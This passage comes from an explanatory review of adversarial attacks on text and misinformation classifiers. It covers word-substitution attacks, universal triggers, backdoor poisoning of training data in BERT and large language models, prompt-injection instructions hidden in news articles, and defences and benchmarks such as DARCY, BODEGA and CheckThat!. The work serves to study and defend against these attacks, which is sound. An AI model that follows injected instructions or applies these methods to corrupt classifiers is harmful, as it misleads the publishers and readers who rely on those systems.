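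SEP-Attack also worked against defended versions of BERT, though less often on news than on film reviews. It changed BERT's label for 33.3% of AG News items when BERT had trained on texts altered by HotFlip, and for 47.1% when BERT used SHIELD, a defence that combines several randomly weighted prediction layers. On the long film reviews, the figures were 85.4% and 97.9%. In a test with 100 Yelp reviews, the attack succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba's commercial sentiment classifier and 75.3% against Google's.

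Two conditions make the attack easier than it might be in practice. The surrogates classified AG News with about 90% accuracy or better, so they had evidently learned the same four classes as the victim. A good surrogate would be harder to build for a publisher's own classifier, which may have different categories and private training data. The attacker also gets ten attempts and learns which one worked, and would succeed less often if they could submit an article only once.

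### Why two papers disagree about HQA-Attack

With 100 queries per item, HQA-Attack flipped BERT's label on 78.0% of AG News items in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but only 33.0% in the SEP-Attack experiments. This is probably because Guo and colleagues set no limit on changed words, whereas the SEP-Attack paper counts an attack as successful only if it changes at most 15% of the words.

The paper does not state outright that this limit also applied to the competing attacks, but the results suggest that it did. The two papers have four attacks in common:

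| Attack, with 100 queries | Average share of words changed without a limit | Success rate in Guo and colleagues' tests | Success rate in the SEP-Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 6.3% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| TextBugger | 7.6% | 23.9% | 27.6% |
| LeapAttack | 31.8% | 78.0% | 30.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.7% | 78.0% | 33.0% |

The papers report nearly the same results for the two attacks that change few words, which a 15% limit would seldom affect. Their results differ widely for the two hard-label attacks, which on average change more than twice as many words as the limit allows. Both figures for HQA-Attack can therefore be right. With 100 queries, it can make BERT misclassify about three quarters of the items, but only about a third if it stays within the limit.

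The same difference prevents a direct comparison between LBA's 78.0% and SEP-Attack's 58.8%. LBA changed 14.3% of the words on average, so it probably changed more than 15% of the words in many texts.

### Large language models on AG News

*SEP-Attack* also reports tests on three large language models, which were instructed to classify each item. After-attack accuracy, in the last column, is calculated from the other two.

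| Victim model | Clean accuracy on AG News | Success rate | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.8% |

GPT-3.5 classified more items correctly than BERT after the attack, but without an attack it misclassified 17.6% of the items, compared with BERT's 7.0%. BERT had learned from labelled examples how AG News divides borderline stories between sections. A language model without that training probably misclassifies many of these stories, and some of its errors may be reasonable answers where the label is debatable.

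This also affects the success rates, which exclude items that the victim misclassified before the attack. If many of the excluded items were borderline for GPT-3.5, the rest were probably more clear-cut and harder to flip. The Yelp results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. GPT-3.5's clean accuracy on Yelp was almost as high as BERT's (95.0% against 97.1%), but the attack succeeded 64.4% of the time against GPT-3.5, compared with 93.0% against BERT.

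The choice of surrogates may matter too. ALBERT and RoBERTa are close relatives of BERT, so a text that fools them is more likely to fool BERT than to fool GPT-3.5. Attacks on GPT-3.5 might succeed more often if the surrogates were large language models, or if the attacker queried GPT-3.5 directly. The results show how well one set of prepared texts transfers, which is a lower bound on how vulnerable these models are.

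Training a large language model on AG News removes the gap in clean accuracy. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this with three families of models in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, then attacked them with full access using a version of Meng and Wattenhofer's geometry-based attack. The accuracy of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters fell from 93.4% to 76.9%, an attack success rate of 17.7%. The attack changed 8.4% of the words, or three to four in an average item.

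Larger models were generally harder to fool, but size helped some families more than others. In Google's T5 family, the attack's success rate fell from 58.1% at 60 million parameters to 21.0% at 3 billion. In Meta's OPT family, it fell only from 25.9% at 125 million to 18.1% at 13 billion. The usual difference between classifying topics and classifying reviews disappeared for the largest Llama model, which the attack fooled on 13.0% of long film reviews, slightly less often than on news.

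These low rates do not prove that the models would withstand other attacks. The original geometry-based attack succeeded far more often against a convolutional network, but it changed about twice the share of words. No experiment has tested both under the same conditions.

### What is known about newer models

Recent attacks on large language models use reviews, factual claims or user requests, and none of the studies from 2025 and 2026 tests a model from those years on classifying news by topic. The PivotAttack tests come closest. They include Gemma 3, a Google model from 2025, and a topic classification task, but that task uses questions from Yahoo instead of news.

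Small edits can also fool models later than GPT-3.5 on reviews. Guo and colleagues' hard-label attack, LBA, flipped the model's verdict on 71.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries and 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200. They call the model GPT-4o, but the version name they give belongs to the smaller GPT-4o mini. LBA changed about a fifth of the words in both cases, and its edits may have really changed the verdict that many of the film reviews expressed. When volunteers read film reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT, they gave the official verdict only 70.4% of the time.

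Edits are much less effective if the attacker does not use the victim's responses to guide them. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack, which prompts a language model to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. On spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements, it fooled GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B at most about 1% of the time. The paper's own method uses one model to explain why the victim chose its label and others to rewrite the text based on that explanation. It flipped the labels of 65.5% of the political statements on GPT-4o and all of them on Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o judged whether the statements it rewrote had kept their meaning, so the 65.5% may include some that had not.

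Transfer attacks may also fail against systems that look up evidence. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checking systems that search the web before judging a claim. Edits generated by four older attacks, including TextFooler and CLARE, on a RoBERTa surrogate fooled three modern systems at most 3.9% of the time, compared with 32% to 42% for SEP-Attack on AG News.

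Part of that gap comes from the task, because a system that finds the relevant evidence depends less on how the claim is worded. But the older attacks also had only one surrogate and ten queries, which is hardly enough for TextFooler to rank the words in a short claim. When GPT-4o rewrote whole claims, using only the systems' true-or-false verdicts as feedback, it succeeded 20% to 40% of the time with the same ten queries. Changing how news is presented can also mislead language models that judge it. In *MANTIS* (2026), four models' average score on Chinese news fell from 69% to between 46% and 52% after rewriting.

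Models that are more accurate on ordinary text are not always more resistant to attack. Accuracy did seem to help in *LimeAttack* (2023), where a hard-label attack on film reviews fooled ChatGPT 25% of the time and the less accurate GPT-3 61% of the time. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compared 41 models on requests to a digital assistant, found no consistent link between accuracy and resistance to random typos. The most accurate model, Qwen2-7B, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. High scores on unaltered news, such as those for sports items in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), are therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform under attack.

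How a classifier uses a language model may also matter. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) built classifiers on the internal vectors of models with up to 32 billion parameters to sort prompts into types such as mathematics and code. Classifiers that compared a prompt's vectors with the typical values for each type tended to withstand misleading rewording better than those with a trained final layer, but the trained ones were usually more accurate on difficult distinctions.

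*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked GPT-5.4-mini, the newest model targeted in these studies, with a small network trained to choose damaging replacements. The network learns from the fall in a model's confidence, so it needs more information than a hard-label attack. It cut BERT's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another to about 2% or less, with an average of 13 to 16 queries. Even an untrained version cut accuracy to between 2% and 6%.

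GPT-5.4-mini was tested on refusing harmful requests. Under attack, 93% or 84% of its responses remained safe, depending on which of two safety programs judged them, compared with 12% or 42% for GPT-3.5. This is a large improvement, but refusing harmful requests is a different task from classifying news. The researchers left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro because their providers may ban accounts that send harmful prompts. Tests that use altered news reports should not carry that risk.

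## Can one inserted phrase fool a classifier on any article?

One inserted phrase can sometimes fool a classifier on most articles. Adding the same three words to the start of every AG News item cut an LSTM's accuracy from 93% to 25%, no better than guessing. Such phrases have rarely worked on AG News classifiers built on BERT, unless the attacker also tampered with the training so that the model learned to link the phrase to a label. Large language models that classify news from a prompt have a different weakness, because they may follow an instruction hidden in the article.

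### Searching for a universal trigger

Most attacks start afresh with each article. A universal trigger is a fixed word or phrase that works on many articles. Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, searched for the phrase w that gives the classifier the highest average loss:

w\* = argmax_w E_x[loss(y, f(w ⊕ x))]

Here ⊕ means insertion, y is the correct label of article x, and E_x is the average over all articles. To push articles into a chosen class, the attacker minimises the average loss for that class instead.

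The search begins with random words. For each article, the program computes the gradient for each trigger word's vector, moves the vector in that direction and picks the vocabulary word nearest to the result. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) start from "the the the" and use HotFlip's estimate to compare all possible replacements at once, averaging the gradient over a batch of texts. Either search needs full access to a model, but anyone can then paste the finished phrase into an article without querying the classifier.

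Behjati and colleagues tested three kinds of LSTM on AG News, with these accuracies:

| Words inserted at the start | Standard LSTM | LSTM that averages its outputs | LSTM that reads in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 87.9% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 25.2% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 25.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Inserting the single word "abandonware", a term for software that its maker no longer supports, halved the standard LSTM's accuracy. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Position also mattered, as the standard LSTM still scored 88.7% with one trigger word at the end of each item.

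Sci/Tech was the most common label after these attacks. Behjati and colleagues suggest that technical words rarely occur in other sections, so the classifier treats them as strong evidence for Sci/Tech. When they used five inserted words to push articles toward a particular class, accuracy fell to 25.1% with Sci/Tech as the target but only to 46.0% with Sports.

### Which models resist

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) used Wallace and colleagues' method to get models to label AG News items as Business by inserting three words. The table shows the share of items from other classes that the models then labelled Business. Like BERT, a self-attention network relates every word to every other.

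| Network | Word vectors learned from AG News | Ready-made GloVe vectors | Vectors from BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 100% | 88% | 4% |
| LSTM | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Self-attention | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The trigger words for the convolutional network and the LSTM tended to be strongly associated with the target class in the training data, but this was much less true for the self-attention network. The researchers also matched the 100% and 30% in the first column when they ran the search with just one article and slightly altered copies of its vectors.

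BERT-type models can be much more vulnerable when they learn from few examples. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained RoBERTa on 16 items per AG News class, adding a blank to each item for the model to fill with a word such as "sports" or "business". They then searched for phrases that made the original RoBERTa fill blanks wrongly in Wikipedia text, without using any news or the trained classifier.

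When the attack could try three five-token phrases on each item, it succeeded on 43.9% of AG News items, compared with 5.6% for random words. The rate varied widely with the wording around the blank. On fake news detection, the best set of phrases succeeded 64.5% of the time.

When the researchers used an ordinary classification layer instead of a blank, similar phrases succeeded on only 5.8% of AG News items, compared with 3.0% for random words. The phrases came from the model before it had trained on news, so the low rate doesn't show that such a classifier is safe. An attacker with the finished model's gradients should do better. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), a five-token trigger cut the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews. Topic labels are usually harder to change than review labels,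 so the drop for news would probably be smaller.

Some of the phrases that fooled RoBERTa, such as "Videos Loading Replay", look like leftovers from web pages. Xu, Chen and colleagues think the model learned false associations from badly cleaned pages in its training text. Scraped news often contains similar leftovers, so an editor might not find such a phrase suspicious.

A universal trigger can also make a misinformation detector misclassify most articles. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, trained a convolutional network on more than 4,000 articles, and it reached 75% accuracy. Adding three tokens to the end of each article cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. Readers' average readability scores for 500-word articles fell only from 7.4 to 7.0 out of 10, but these scores don't measure whether readers noticed something odd.

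### Odd-word filters and traps

Triggers often read like nonsense, which makes them easier to catch. A filter called ONION uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. If deleting a word makes the text much more likely, the word probably doesn't belong there.

Xu, Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version that deletes every word whose removal lowers the text's perplexity. It cut the success rate of their universal triggers to between 8% and 20% on hate speech and film reviews. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 5.0 and 2.5 percentage points. The drop could be larger for news, which contains many unusual names.

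Attackers can respond by making the inserted text more natural. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) used a text generator to produce triggers that resemble ordinary English phrases. These triggers were harder to detect, both with automatic checks and by human readers.

An insertion tailored to each text can blend in even better. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) added modifiers in *AdvExpander*, such as "whom I interviewed" after "most people". These additions pushed every model tested below chance accuracy on film reviews and two sentence-comparison tasks. Two of the models had a mathematical guarantee against word replacements, but not against insertions.

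DARCY, a defence by Le and colleagues, deliberately builds weaknesses into the classifier. It chooses a few words for each class, inserts them into articles from other classes and trains the classifier to assign those articles to the class the words were chosen for. An attacker's search for triggers then tends to find these weaknesses, and a second network detects their effect on the classifier.

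With five trap words per class, DARCY caught 94.0% of the attacks on a BERT model trained on AG News and raised false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary items. The attacker in this test tried to avoid the traps by skipping the 20 most promising words at each step. With one trap word per class, DARCY caught only 40.7% of the attacks. Le and colleagues found that detection weakens considerably when the attacker has access to the second network and can search for triggers it misses.

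### Planting a trigger in the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can create a weakness instead of searching for one. In a standard backdoor attack, the attacker chooses a trigger t and a target class y\*, inserts t into some articles from other classes and changes their labels to y\*. The training set then contains normal pairs (x, y) and poisoned pairs (x ⊕ t, y\*), and the model learns to treat t as a reliable sign of y\*. Ordinary articles don't contain the trigger, so the model still classifies them correctly and a normal accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

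Researchers have tested several kinds of trigger on AG News:

- **Rare words.** *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) uses meaningless strings such as "cf" and "mn", inserting one, three or five into each text.
- **Sentences.** The same paper inserts "no cross, no crown" at a random position. The phrase is readable but has nothing to do with the story.
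- **Syntax.** *Hidden Killer* (2021) inserts nothing. A program rewrites each text to follow a rare sentence pattern, such as a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause. "Shares fell after the forecast" might become "When the forecast came out, shares fell." The paper reports success rates of almost 100%.

Style can also be a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites texts to resemble the Bible or poetry.

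An attacker can succeed by poisoning only a few per cent of the training data. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023), the trigger is the way a language model rewords a text. Poisoning 3% of AG News, equivalent to 3,600 of the full 120,000 training items, gave a 91.0% success rate. Poisoning a larger share raised the success rate but lowered accuracy on clean articles.

An attacker who can't change the labels must poison articles that already belong to the target class. The model can classify these articles from their normal content, so it is less likely to learn the trigger. *Kallima* (2022) poisoned 10% of one AG News class, or 2.5% of the whole training set. Two of its triggers did poorly at that level and passed 90% success only when 32% of the class, or 8% of the whole set, was poisoned. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) found that accuracy on clean text stayed normal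 when 1% of the data was poisoned in this way. It also reports that longer trigger phrases work better, although they are easier to notice.

A backdoor can also come with a downloaded model. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on 30,000 Wikipedia sentences so that six rare strings would each produce a fixed internal vector. The backdoor survived further training on news topics. At least one of the strings changed the label on every AG News item the model had classified correctly, while accuracy on clean items stayed close to normal.

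Success rates for syntactic triggers need more caution, because the rewriting can garble a news item. One rewritten AG News text in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* begins "when friday friday was mr. greenspan, mr." A model may misclassify such a text without any backdoor. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) found that models trained only on clean data scored 78% to 81% on syntactically rewritten AG News items, compared with about 90% on items with inserted words or sentences. To exclude such errors, *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counts only the success that comes from the backdoor, which was about 1% for a style trigger on one hate speech dataset.

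### Finding and removing planted triggers

Odd-word filters work against some backdoors but not others. *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels* (2021) reports that one such filter, ONION, works well against rare-word triggers but has almost no effect on the paper's own attack, which adds no trigger to the text. In the same paper, rewriting the sentence structure before classification lowered the success rate of syntactic triggers by 36 percentage points.

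Filtering worked less well for Xu, Chen and colleagues, even against rare words. Their planted strings still succeeded 88% of the time on hate speech and 80% on film reviews after filtering. Their simplified filter may be weaker than ONION, and their attacker could try several strings on each text.

Inspecting the training data can catch triggers that read naturally. Poisoned articles share a feature that the model has learned to use, so the model's vectors for them often form a small, tight cluster. Chapagain and colleagues used such clusters to find suspicious articles and work out the likely trigger, then repaired the model.

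An older repair method trains the model to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. Since the class probabilities must add up to 1, this raises the probability of the other classes, and the trigger may simply start causing a different error. Chapagain and colleagues instead insert the suspected trigger into clean articles and train the model to give the same answer with and without it. If p and q are the two sets of class probabilities, the main term to minimise is

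KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. Other terms preserve accuracy on clean articles and keep the model close to its previous state.

In the AG News tests, the attacker poisoned 10% of the articles outside the target class. The table shows how often triggered articles from other classes still received the target label after the repair.

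| Model | Rare words | Sentence | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| DistilBERT | 10.0% | 10.3% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.3% | 9.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 9.3% | 10.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.7% | 14.7% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on clean items was about 90%. For BERT with rare words as the trigger, accuracy on triggered items was 90.4%, about the same as for a model trained only on clean data (89.6%), so the repair had removed almost all of the trigger's effect. The defense failed on Mistral with the syntactic trigger, where accuracy on triggered items was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the clean model. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how many of the poisoned articles the clustering found, so either the detection or the repair could have caused the failure.

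### What an attacker can do with scraped articles

An attacker who publishes articles on the web controls their text but usually not their labels. If people label the articles by hand, the attacker has to rely on poisoned articles that are correctly labelled. To match the shares of poisoned articles in *Kallima* on a collection the size of AG News, the attacker would need to get between 3,000 and 9,600 articles into one class. That is a lot for one website, unless the collection draws on few sources or the attacker's text reaches many outlets through syndication.

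Automatic labelling makes the attack easier. The Sogou News labels came from web addresses, for example, so a site owner could have given an article a false label by publishing it in the wrong section. An attacker also needs fewer poisoned articles when the training set is smaller. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019) reports a success rate of up to about 95% with 100 poisoned texts, which made up 1% of the data, though it did not use news.

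To use the backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into later articles. A publisher can easily do this to influence the labels of its own stories, but it is much harder for someone targeting another outlet's reporting. Universal triggers and hidden instructions don't require access to the training data, so they are realistic threats even when the training set is clean.

### Instructions hidden in an article

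A large language model receives the user's request and the article as one stream of text. If the article contains an instruction to return a particular label, the model may follow it instead of classifying the story. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no gradients, can write the instruction in plain language, and can hide it in a part of a web page that scrapers collect but readers never see.

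The closest measurements come from attacks on language models that judge the quality of other models' answers. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) used an evolutionary search to improve the injected text, with access only to the judge's responses. The attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Attacks developed against one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, and open models were consistently more vulnerable than proprietary ones.

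These rates may not carry over to news topics. A judge, like a classifier, picks from a fixed set of verdicts, but the quality of an answer is more debatable than whether a football report belongs under Sports. The higher rates also come from attacks the search had adapted to the model, so a single instruction pasted into an article would probably work less often.

Maloyan reduced the 73.8% to 19.3% by taking a majority vote among seven different models. An instruction then has to work on at least four of them to succeed. The drawback is that all seven models have to classify each article.

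Other defences try to separate instructions from data. The simplest marks the article as untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any commands in it. Others filter out suspicious sentences before the article reaches the model. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) note in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* that both approaches often fail when the attacker rephrases the instruction.

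Their own filter checks whether each sentence fits the user's request and the surrounding text. It computes a vector for the request and document together, removes one sentence, computes the vector again and takes the difference. A classifier uses this difference and the sentence's own vector to decide whether to delete the sentence. Training on paraphrased attacks makes the filter harder to evade. In tests with AI agents, it beat existing defences at blocking attacks, at letting the agents finish their work, or at both. A filter for news would also have to keep quoted commands, such as those in a report about prompt injection.

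Limiting the model's output to the permitted labels prevents other kinds of unwanted output, but the model can still return the label the attacker wants. A BERT classifier trained on labelled news avoids this problem because it does not follow instructions.

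## How well do misinformation detectors withstand small edits?

Small edits can change how a misinformation detector classifies most texts if the attacker can test hundreds or thousands of versions of each. When researchers allowed only 50 tries per text, the best of five attacks changed BERT's classification of 30% of full-length news articles, and two of the others changed none. The edits also do more damage than in topic classification, because changing a name or date can make a true claim false.

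### Judging credibility from wording

The vocabulary of a football report shows its topic, but whether the sentence "The bridge collapsed on Tuesday" is true depends on facts outside the text. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) lists three kinds of evidence that detectors use: writing style, the truth of individual claims, and the story's context in social and traditional media. A detector that sees only the article has to rely on style. It learns which wording went with unreliable news in its training data, such as emotive or exaggerated language. An attacker can therefore tone down that wording and leave a false claim intact.

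Early results suggested that detectors were fairly robust. TextFooler was less effective against fake news detectors than against topic or review classifiers, and ROCKET rarely fooled a news credibility classifier. But almost every study used different data, detectors and attacks, so the results were hard to compare.

Batool, Canino and colleagues designed a transfer attack that uses a simple surrogate model, such as a logistic regression, to avoid sending a live platform large numbers of queries (*A Black-box Adversarial Attack on Fake News Detection Systems*, 2024). In their illustration, a claim that eating garlic prevents coronavirus infection gets past the detector when "@" replaces the letter "a" in several places.

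They ran their experiments on LIAR, a collection of 12,800 short statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They merged its six ratings into two, counting "half-true" statements as real and "barely true" ones as fake. Many statements therefore fall near the border between real and fake, where a small edit is most likely to change the detector's answer.

### The four tasks in BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, a benchmark that runs the same attacks on the same detectors across four tasks. Each task has a test set of 400 to 416 texts.

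| Task | What the detector reads | What counts as non-credible | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | a news article | it comes from a website that journalists rated as hyperpartisan | 709 words |
| Propaganda | one sentence from a news article | it uses at least one of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving | 24 words |
| Fact checking | a claim and passages from Wikipedia | the passages refute the claim | 41 words |
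| Rumours | a Twitter post and the replies to it | the first post has no reliable source | 320 words |

Only the fact-checking labels indicate whether a statement is true. For hyperpartisan news, journalists from BuzzFeed and Media Bias/Fact Check rated whole websites, and each article inherited its website's label. An article therefore counts as credible or non-credible regardless of its own accuracy. When an edit changes the verdict from non-credible to credible, the detector no longer classifies the article as typical of a hyperpartisan site, but the article may never have contained a false statement.

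The rumour labels also describe the source. One of the paper's examples of a non-credible thread starts with true reports that the suspects in the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* had been killed. Propaganda techniques can likewise accompany true statements. None of the four tasks measures whether readers believed anything, so a successful attack shows only that the detector's output changed.

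The models under attack are an LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Gemma, an open language model from Google, all trained on each task. Even before an attack, they score much lower than topic classifiers do. BERT's F1 score was 0.94 for fact checking, 0.75 for hyperpartisan news and for rumours, and 0.64 for propaganda. F1 combines how many non-credible texts a detector catches with how often its warnings are right. The attacker sees the detector's confidence and may send any number of queries, though Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms currently reveal far less.

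### How the BODEGA score works

Most studies set a limit on changes and then measure how often the attack succeeds. BODEGA sets no limit, and instead gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a program originally designed to compare machine-written sentences with reference sentences. Character similarity is

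1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

In one of the paper's examples, a 131-character sentence about the Trump administration begins "Despite the hysteria of the left". The LSTM was 95% confident that it was propaganda. BERT-Attack tried 26 versions and found that replacing "Despite" with "Given" changed the verdict, with 55% confidence. The sentence should still count as propaganda, because it keeps the loaded word "hysteria". The replacement takes six character edits, so character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or 0.954. If BLEURT rated the similarity in meaning at 0.75, the score would be 1 × 0.75 × 0.954 = 0.72.

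The benchmark averages this score over all the texts, counting failed attacks as 0. Because the score multiplies its components, an attack can't score well if it destroys the text. SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text, changed 82% of the verdicts on news articles, but so little of the original remained that its average score was 0.00.

In its untargeted tests, BODEGA counts any change of verdict in its confusion figures, even from wrong to right, so these figures are not the same as attack success rates. The detectors probably misjudged about a quarter of the news articles before any attack, so some of the changes may have been corrections. The targeted tests avoid this problem by using only non-credible texts that the detector had correctly identified.

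### Which tasks are easiest to attack?

BERT-Attack had the best score on hyperpartisan news, fact checking and rumours. On propaganda, a genetic algorithm scored slightly higher (0.49) but needed 887 queries per sentence. The table shows BERT-Attack's untargeted results, averaged over the four detectors.

| Task | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | Queries per text | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
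| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 0.63 | 910 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 0.69 | 76 | 0.46 |
| Fact checking | 83% | 0.72 | 153 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | 62% | 0.42 | 860 | 0.25 |

Long articles can be changed in many places, but finding the right ones takes many queries. Rumour threads are also long, yet they were the hardest to attack. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each reply may give its own clue to the rumour's credibility, and that language models trained on well-formed text work poorly on tweets. Misspellings kept more of the meaning than word replacements did, but they worked less often. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, changed only 33% of the verdicts on news articles.

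An attack's success also depends on which label the attacker wants. Against BERT, the best score on rumours was 0.20 in untargeted attacks, where any change of label counted, but 0.39 when the attacker had to make a rumour look credible. The untargeted results therefore understate how easily someone spreading rumours could fool the detector. One possible reason for the gap is that only about a third of the threads are rumours, so the detector may lean towards the "credible" label.

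### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In targeted fact checking, the best attack had a BODEGA score of 0.52 against the larger Gemma model, 27% higher than the 0.41 against BERT. The paper's summary describes attacks on Gemma as up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, but that figure compares BODEGA scores, not success rates, and comes from this one task. The table gives the best targeted score for each detector, and higher scores mean greater vulnerability.

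| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Gemma, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The larger Gemma model was more vulnerable than BERT on three tasks, but far more robust on hyperpartisan news, the only task that uses whole articles. Two of the three differences are small, and the targeted tests for propaganda and rumours used fewer than 150 texts each, so they could be due to chance. In the untargeted tests, the larger Gemma model did better than BERT on both propaganda and news. These results show that a larger model is not reliably safer, but not that larger models are generally easier to fool.

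### What the edits did to the text

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts from each task, all produced by BERT-Attack in untargeted attacks on the LSTM. They judged that 82.5% kept enough of their meaning for the original label to apply. These were the best examples against the weakest detector, so the share among all successful attacks is probably lower.

The tasks differed greatly. All 20 propaganda sentences passed, and half kept exactly the same meaning, such as one in which "homes" became "houses". Changing a comma to a question mark flipped one fact-checking verdict. In 13 of the 20 news articles, the edits changed the meaning of only a few minor sentences. One article reported that the Syrian army had retaken the east of Aleppo, and the attack changed "east" to "south". The article is still just as partisan, so its label holds, but it now contains an error.

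Eight of the rumour threads and five of the fact-checking texts had changed too much. In one fact-checking text, the evidence described *Hannah and Her Sisters* as a 1986 film, and the attack changed the year in the claim to 1987. The LSTM then correctly rejected the claim. BODEGA still gave this text one of its highest scores because only one character had changed.

### The CheckThat! contest

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams tried to improve on these attacks. The organisers added a fifth task, identifying tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. They also added a RoBERTa detector trained on texts altered by BERT-Attack, and kept the detector secret until a week before the deadline.

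The organisers ranked the teams by average BODEGA score. They then took 100 successful attacks from each team, all against the RoBERTa detector on the fact-checking task, and asked people whether the altered text had kept its meaning. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often each attack both changed the verdict and kept the meaning.

| Team and main type of edit | Average BODEGA score, all tasks | Fact-checking verdicts changed | Of these, kept their meaning | Both |
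|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact: replaced words | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners: replaced or deleted words | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz: look-alike characters, split words | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri: replaced words | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP: look-alike characters, replaced words | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI: look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

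The human ratings almost reverse the ranking. The two leading teams changed every verdict, but about nine in ten of their altered texts no longer had the same meaning. OpenFact often changed times and places, which a fact-checker has to verify. MMU_NLP did best at changing the verdict while preserving the meaning, although its average score was lower than that of the original BERT-Attack (0.43).

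Meaning is hardest to preserve in fact checking, so the word-replacement attacks would probably do better on propaganda or whole articles. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. The first two raters, one from a competing team and one from the organisers, agreed only moderately, and a third settled their disagreements. The raters judged only whether the edits preserved meaning, not whether the text looked suspicious. The character normalisation described earlier would also reverse many of the look-alike character swaps, but replaced words are much harder to reverse.

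Training the RoBERTa detector on BERT-Attack's examples helped it resist BERT-Attack, which changed 67% of its verdicts on news articles, compared with 96% of BERT's. The training gave little protection against new attacks. OpenFact still changed 99% of the RoBERTa detector's verdicts, and TextTrojaners changed all of them.

### BeamAttack and the cost of near-certain success

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the TextTrojaners entry, which extends an earlier attack by other researchers. Both versions are called BeamAttack. The extended attack uses RoBERTa to suggest replacements for the most important words, and at each step it can also delete a word or leave it alone. Like HotFlip, it keeps several promising versions of the text at once. It continues until it has found a set number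 that change the verdict, then chooses the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

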